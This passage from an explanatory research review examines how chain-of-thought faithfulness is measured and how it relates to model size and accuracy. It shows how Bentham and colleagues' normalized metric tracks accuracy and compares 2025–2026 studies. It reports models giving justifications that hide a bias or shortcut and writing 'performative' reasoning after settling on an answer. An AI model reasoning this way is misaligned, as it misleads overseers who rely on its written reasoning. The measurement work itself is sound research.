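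Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three families of open models and found similar patterns in some of them. They also found the test flawed, because a weak model may choose the same letter for every question, which keeps its answers the same regardless of its reasoning. The table shows this for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. For the last column, they ordered the options differently in the two conditions and checked whether the model chose the same option, not the same letter.

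| Model | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Same answer, same order (%) | Same answer, different order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 23 | 100 | 25 |
| Pythia 410M | 25 | 91 | 26 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24 | 34 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73 | 76 | 67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 92 | 92 | 89 |

With the options in the same order, the smallest Pythia and the largest Llama look about equally unfaithful. Changing the order makes their scores differ, but the values in the last column then closely follow accuracy.

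The main correction that Bentham and colleagues propose is a division:

normalized unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same with reasoning) / (share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled)

Both answers in the denominator come from the model without reasoning. After this correction, the weakest models no longer scored high compared with the capable ones. However, the corrected scores were strongly related to accuracy, with an R² of 0.740 across all models and benchmarks, up from 0.025. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure is too reductive and warn against using it to assess faithfulness.

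The division itself produces much of this relationship. Suppose a model always answers a share *a* of four-option questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, and its written reasoning never affects its answers. The answer stays the same on all the questions in that share and on a quarter of the others, so the numerator is a + (1 − a)/4, which is also the model's accuracy. After shuffling, the chosen option has the same letter a quarter of the time, so the denominator is 1/4. Normalized unfaithfulness is therefore four times the accuracy. It rises from 1 for a model that always picks at random to 4 for one that is always correct, although the reasoning affects neither model's answers.

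If the model instead chooses a fixed letter whenever it doesn't know the answer, the score rises from 1 when it knows nothing to 1.6 when it knows half the answers and 4 when it knows them all, even though only its knowledge has changed.

Capable models may still depend on their reasoning less than weaker ones do, since a model that can already answer without writing out the steps may have less need for them. But reaching the same answer without the steps does not show that the steps misdescribe how the model reached it with them.

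### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use other measures, and their results conflict on the effect of size. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares twelve reasoning models, using a Claude Sonnet model to judge faithfulness. The number of active parameters, those a model uses for each token, explained only 7% of the variation in faithfulness. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9% with 37 billion active parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9% with 5.1 billion. Two models with 32 billion each, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

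These pairs show that size alone poorly predicts a model's score. They are weaker evidence that size has no effect, because with twelve models a relationship must explain about 33% of the variation to be statistically significant. The models also differ in training and design.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares models of different sizes within one family, DeepSeek-R1. It trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer while the model was still reasoning. On a set of exam questions, larger models' answers were generally easier to predict at the start, although the 7B, 14B and 32B versions were similar. The study links size to performative reasoning, in which a model continues to write steps after it has effectively settled on an answer. It also suggests that larger models know more of the answers. If so, the same questions are easier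 for them, and the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of difficulty.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). This is compatible with the probe results, because a model can represent the likely answer early and still follow its written steps if they lead elsewhere. "Faithfulness" can refer to either property, so anyone claiming that it rises or falls with size must specify which one.

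Training a model to reason at length may also affect its faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that models trained this way are generally more faithful than others, but still give justifications that hide a bias or an illogical shortcut.

Answer accuracy still complicates the measurement of faithfulness when people judge the reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures with human annotations for four models. It scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that the measure rates a random unfaithful example as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. Checking only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, and only a language model acting as a judge scored higher (0.782). One reason is that 69% of the unfaithful examples had wrong answers.

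This is the opposite of the same-answer test, where more accurate models look less faithful. Whether a strong or a weak model's reasoning seems more faithful can therefore depend on the measure.

### Which remedies carry over

Separating right answers from wrong ones is a useful first step for written reasoning. Suppose two models are both unfaithful on 10% of their right answers and 50% of their wrong ones, but one is 90% accurate and the other 50%. Their overall rates of unfaithfulness are 14% and 30%, and the gap comes entirely from accuracy, so it disappears when right and wrong answers are compared separately. However, each model gets different questions wrong, so some difference in difficulty remains. The automatic measures are also less useful on wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues found that these measures scored 0.63 to 0.67 on right answers, but none was detectably better than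 chance on wrong ones. The judge scored 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

Min-max scaling works in principle for circuits, but finding the limits takes too much computation. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so even the narrowest beam search would need about a billion model runs. Using the best circuit found so far as a lower bound on the best possible score takes less computation. *Query Circuits* did something similar by generating nine paraphrases of each question, finding a circuit for each version and keeping the one with the best NDF. On exam questions, this reached an NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, where the standard method needed 200,000. The standard method's small circuits therefore scored low largely because it missed better ones, not because Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is hard to explain.

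The same procedure reached a score of only about 0.4 with 5,000 edges on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But those edges are 0.3% of the larger model's total, compared with 1.3% of the smaller one's. Both scores are also lower bounds, so the larger model may have equally good circuits that the search missed. Written reasoning doesn't even have a fixed set of alternatives to search, because a model could write any text.

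Ranking works for circuit-finding methods on the same model, as it does for attribution methods. It is less useful for written reasoning because the model produces the explanation itself, so there are usually no competing methods to rank.

Floors and ceilings are easier to apply to circuits and written reasoning. On exam questions, random circuits get an NDF of 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0, so a comparison between models should include each model's own random score. For written reasoning, repeating the runs would measure how often answers change by chance. Bentham and colleagues generated the reasoning with random sampling, so a second chain of thought could lead to a different answer from the first. If 15% of a model's answers change between two runs with reasoning, and 20% change when the reasoning is removed, the 20% is weak evidence that the model depends on its reasoning.
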